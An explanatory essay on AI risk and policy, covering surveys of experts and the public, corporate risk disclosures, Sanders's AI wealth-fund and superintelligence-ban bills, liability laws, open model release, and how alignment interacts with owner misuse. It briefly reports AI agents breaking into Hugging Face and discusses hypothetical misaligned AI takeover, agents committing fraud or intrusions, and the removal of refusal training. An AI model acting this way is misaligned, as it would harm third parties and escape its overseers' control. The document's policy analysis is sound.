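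### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other participants were asked a narrower question, how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

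A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the doubling must come from the wording or from differences between the groups. A "5% chance" here is therefore a rough expression of worry more than a measurement. About 71% of the researchers also expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI would worsen economic inequality. They answered in late 2023, when AI agents could do very little.

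Professional forecasters think an AI catastrophe is less likely than AI specialists do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, put it at about 0.4%. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but for a disaster that kills about 800 million people rather than one million. Superforecasters built their record on questions that resolve within a few years, and neither they nor anyone else has a record of correctly predicting extinction.

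Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but they may also have had little reason to study ideas they found implausible.

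The Delphi panel split in much the same way. Some experts commented that AI has no goals of its own and only reproduces the human values in its training, while others thought misalignment was unlikely but could quickly become catastrophic. These disagreements are about how AI works, so more surveys cannot settle them.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about risks with no historical record, including misalignment and the concentration of power. The experts took both seriously, which is a good reason not to dismiss either. But an average of their guesses about events that have never happened is much weaker evidence of how likely those events are.

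### How the public sees it

The people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, and national polls show a similar pattern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a YouGov poll earlier that summer, about four in ten people said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race.

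People may worry more about losing their jobs than about extinction because job loss seems more likely, even if they think extinction would be worse. Polls about jobs also do not measure whom people blame. A translator who fears for her income might blame the technology, her employer or the company that sells the software.

A fairer test would be to ask the same people, on the same scale, how worried they are about companies using AI to take advantage of them and about AI that nobody can control. It would also need to be more recent than these two polls, which both came before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

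The public and the experts differ most clearly over work. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of AI experts. The experts may understand the technology better, but they are also less likely to lose their jobs to it. The Delphi panel was more concerned than these experts, giving inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

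### What large companies admit

Companies hardly mention either danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none. The others mostly named risks that could bring lawsuits or direct losses:

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
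|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

Companies on the list were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the Delphi panel thought most severe than other risks. Many of them only use AI, and a food company has little reason to discuss misalignment in its annual report. Companies that build general-purpose AI do have reason to discuss it, but of the 13 in the top 100, only 2 acknowledged misalignment, while 11 acknowledged discrimination.

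A company's silence about a risk is weak evidence of what it believes, since it may manage the risk without publishing anything. Incentives explain the pattern at least as well as beliefs do. Discrimination by a company's software can cost that company money, while much of the harm from misalignment could fall on everyone else. The concentration of power may even be good for shareholders, so a company has little reason to list it as a threat to their investment.

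The documents date from early 2026 or before, and the sample includes only companies that were already publicly traded. That leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most prominent companies warning about misalignment. Anthropic has since warned of existential risks in its share prospectus, so a new search would find at least one large company that acknowledges the danger.

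## Do the two views call for different remedies?

The two views mostly call for different remedies. Taxes, competition law and public ownership change who gains from AI and who decides how to use it. Safety research, testing and limits on development change how an AI system behaves, or whether anyone builds it. A few remedies could help with both dangers.

| Remedy | Against owners who extract wealth | Against systems with wrong goals |
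|---|---|---|
| Taxes on AI profits | Return some of the money to the public | Do little |
| Competition law | Gives customers somewhere else to go | Could backfire if more rivals cut corners to keep up |
| Limits on personalised pricing | Stop one kind of overcharging | Do nothing |
| Safety research | May give owners more obedient tools | Tackles the cause |
| Tests and licences before release | May shut out small competitors | Can stop a dangerous system if the tests detect it |
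| Liability for harm | Makes harmful conduct expensive | Makes carelessness expensive, up to what the company can pay |
| Audits, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Reveal what companies hide | Reveal what systems did |

### Half the stock of the AI companies

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, holds both views and introduced a bill for each in 2026. In a June opinion piece, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he wrote that Wall Street sees AI as "the next great wealth-extracting machine". Three months later he proposed banning AI that people cannot control.

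His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would pay a tax in newly issued stock, enough to give the government half of the company's shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, so someone who owned 10% of it would then own 5%. Neither the company nor the government would spend any cash. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate those from their AI work.

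Seven commissioners would cast the votes attached to the government's shares. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by leaders in Congress, with no more than four from one party. They would appoint directors who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. But with exactly half the votes, the government could block a proposal more easily than it could pass one. For example, it might be able to stop a merger but not end a training run that the managers had already started.

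Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments or on services such as health care. Sanders estimates that the fund would hold about $7 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. Five percent of that would be about $1,030 a year for each of some 340 million Americans. People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank that defends the bill, counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and a Gemini separated from Google, and values half of their stock at just over $1 trillion. Five percent of that would be about $150 a year per person.

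The bill also bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends. Because the shareholders who own the other half would receive the same dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to receive $350 billion. That is unlikely while they are spending so heavily to stay ahead, so the public might own half of a very valuable industry for years and see little money from it.

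Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* describes Sanders's tax as confiscation, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders calls it a tax, which requires no compensation, and the courts would probably have to decide which it is. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, fears censorship and surveillance by a government that controls AI, according to NewsX. People's Policy Project replies that Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model without owning any of the company.

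Some people who share Bernie Sanders's aims also dislike his method. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that a government that owns half of an industry has a reason to deregulate it. They think Norway's stakes in oil companies have held back its climate policy. They would rather tax AI companies, for instance on the energy their data centres use, and fund a public AI model that private ones have to compete with. Switzerland has already built one, Apertus, though it performs well below the best private models.

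People's Policy Project answers that public owners pursue whatever goals officials give them, and that an owner can act faster than a regulator. The bill gives its commissioners goals other than profit. But Congress would still come to depend on money that shrinks when AI companies do badly, as oil states depend on the price of oil.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders's other bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written with the Texas congressman Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had safety rules in place. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means permanently dissolving the company. The bill would also commit the United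 States to seeking a worldwide ban.

The definition has already caused problems. The summary from 3 September covered AI that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some existing models arguably do. Walker's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's president said its newest model might count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the definition required AI either to exceed people in most domains or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

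A regulator would still have to decide how many domains count as most, and a company might not know it was breaking the ban until it had finished training the system. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the pause covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This makes the pause easier to enforce, because a company can work out the number of calculations in advance. The threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. The wealth fund bill uses the same threshold and requires the Treasury to adjust it every year.

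Several employees of AI companies support the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The usual objection is that China would carry on developing superintelligence. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors would probably have to count chips and data centres instead.

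Sanders's two bills also conflict with each other. Much of the value of AI companies depends on what investors expect from future models. If a ban on superintelligence cut that value by 40%, a $7 trillion public fund would lose $2.8 trillion. The government could pass the ban first and then take its half of the stock at the lower price, but if it already owned the stock, it would have a strong reason not to pass the ban.

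Neither bill has passed, and Sanders plans to bring back the ban when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so earlier forecasts that assumed a Republican Congress are out of date. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that they might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump has said of superintelligence that he will "encourage it, not rein it in", and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. With 56 and 261 seats, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to do that.

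Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law early in 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and thinks Trump might sign it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings first and says a comprehensive law may not pass without another major incident. Neither forecast includes a ban on superintelligence or public ownership of half the industry.

### Would fairer incentives be enough?

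Schneier, a security expert, opposes pauses altogether. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published in August 2026, he argued that a pause addresses technology when the problem is incentives. In his example, an AI assistant could give every doctor more time with patients, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. Market incentives determine which happens, and a pause in research would not change them.

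Schneier would make companies pay for the energy they use and the environmental damage they do, tax their profits, enforce competition law and give them legal duties to people other than their main shareholders. He also thinks pledges to hold back are futile, because Chinese developers keep releasing strong models that anyone can use.

This is a good argument about the doctors' jobs, but fairer ownership would not make the assistant's goals easier to check or correct. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only a month before Schneier's essay appeared.

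Schneier accepts that AI also has technical problems, and says the large developers have made it better at staying within its limits. So he and Sanders really disagree about whether developers can solve those problems in time without a pause. A pause that left incentives unchanged might only delay the race. Sanders's pause would change them to some extent, because it would last until a regulator had written rules and begun reviewing models.

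### Making companies pay and report

Liability can work against both dangers because a court does not have to know whether a person or a machine came up with the harmful plan. Suppose better isolation for a company's agents costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying, but the company has no financial reason to buy it if it never pays for accidents. If it always pays, isolation saves it an expected $4 million. If victims discover the cause and win in court only a quarter of the time, that saving falls to $1 million, which is less than the isolation costs.

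A draft bill by Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan would let people sue developers when an AI does something that would be illegal for a person, according to National Law Review. That could cover both an agent that defrauds a supplier and one that breaks into another company's computers. In October 2026, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill on cyberattacks by AI agents. It would make operators, and sometimes developers, liable under civil and criminal law, according to Key4biz's *AI e data center, adesso cosa faranno i dem in USA?*.

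Liability fails when the harm is larger than the company can pay for, and it is useless after human extinction. It also does little about a $2 overcharge that nobody notices. Audits, mandatory reporting and employees who speak out all help with hidden harm. The public knows about Meta's income from scam advertising mainly because Reuters obtained internal documents.

Three states have passed laws of this kind for the largest AI developers. California's has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic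 took in about $1 million every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A similar Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. It is the first to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws mainly address catastrophes. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its safety plan will not find out whether an online shop overcharges customers who are in a hurry. The same tools could work against extraction, but legislators would have to extend them to companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

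The federal government relies on voluntary commitments, which Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps could reveal problems at companies that no state law yet requires to have an audit. But an auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it.

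### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

If two AI companies agree to delay their next models, customers may have to wait longer for new models and pay more for existing ones. A similar agreement between two petrol companies to sell less petrol would break competition law. The AI companies' purpose may be safety, but the agreement also protects them from being overtaken, which people who distrust the owners would expect them to want.

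Chatbot subscribers made this complaint when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar speeches are weak evidence of an agreement, since several executives could reach the same opinion separately. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

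A pause required by law avoids the problem because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. Sanders's ban would work this way, but his wealth fund might not. The bill forbids the fund's commissioners to vote their shares in any way that coordinates how rival companies compete. This stops the government from running a cartel, but it could also stop the commissioners from slowing all the companies down together.

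### Should anyone be able to download the best models?

People who fear the owners' power often want developers to release their models openly. Open models hold down prices. They also spread power, because no single owner can cut off everyone who depends on them. Schneier praises China's smaller, cheaper open models, as well as Apertus.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls open release the method most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone who has the whole model can undo that with a little further training. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. This matters for misalignment too, because nobody could reliably switch off every copy of an open model that turned out to have a dangerous goal.

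Keeping models closed doesn't guarantee safety either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even the US National Security Agency and the CIA have had serious security breaches. A thief can retrain a stolen model just as its developer could.

One compromise is to release models openly a year or two after they first appear, once people have had time to find the dangers and prepare defences. Ordinary businesses would get most of the benefit, but the leading companies would keep their advantage with customers who need the newest model.

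### The danger of an AI that obeys

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned that safety research could strengthen the owners. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a would-be dictator could rely on a superintelligence only if it carried out his orders.

The same methods can help or harm people. Developers train models on people's ratings to make the models helpful, which also makes them more useful to criminals. Another method changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to honesty, and can make the model more honest or less. Anthropic's researchers admitted in 2022 that one of their training methods made it easier to build harmful systems.

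Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think people have to choose which of the two dangers to address. In principle, developers could align an AI with the interests of everyone it affects, not just those of its owner. A debt collector could not use such a system to forge court orders, because it would also take into account the interests of the people he wanted to frighten. But the developers would have to resist the temptation to make it serve them first, and anyone who could retrain it could change whose interests it served. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think good governance is also essential.

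A calculation with invented figures shows how the remedies depend on each other. Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence takes over in half of cases, and that the owners of an obedient one use it to dominate everyone else in 20% of cases.

| Chance that alignment works | Chance that owners misuse an obedient system | Risk of takeover by AI | Risk of domination by owners | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
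| 50% | 20% | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| 90% | 20% | 5% | 18% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

Better alignment lowers the total risk here but nearly doubles the risk from the owners. Adding checks on the owners then cuts the total by more than half. If an obedient system were more likely to lead to disaster than a misaligned one, alignment research would increase the total risk, and the checks would have to come first.

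A ban on superintelligence would prevent both outcomes if it worked, since there would be no system to rebel or to carry out harmful orders. Casar made this argument for the bill, warning of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". People would give up whatever cures and wealth such a system might have brought. A government strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere would also need close oversight.
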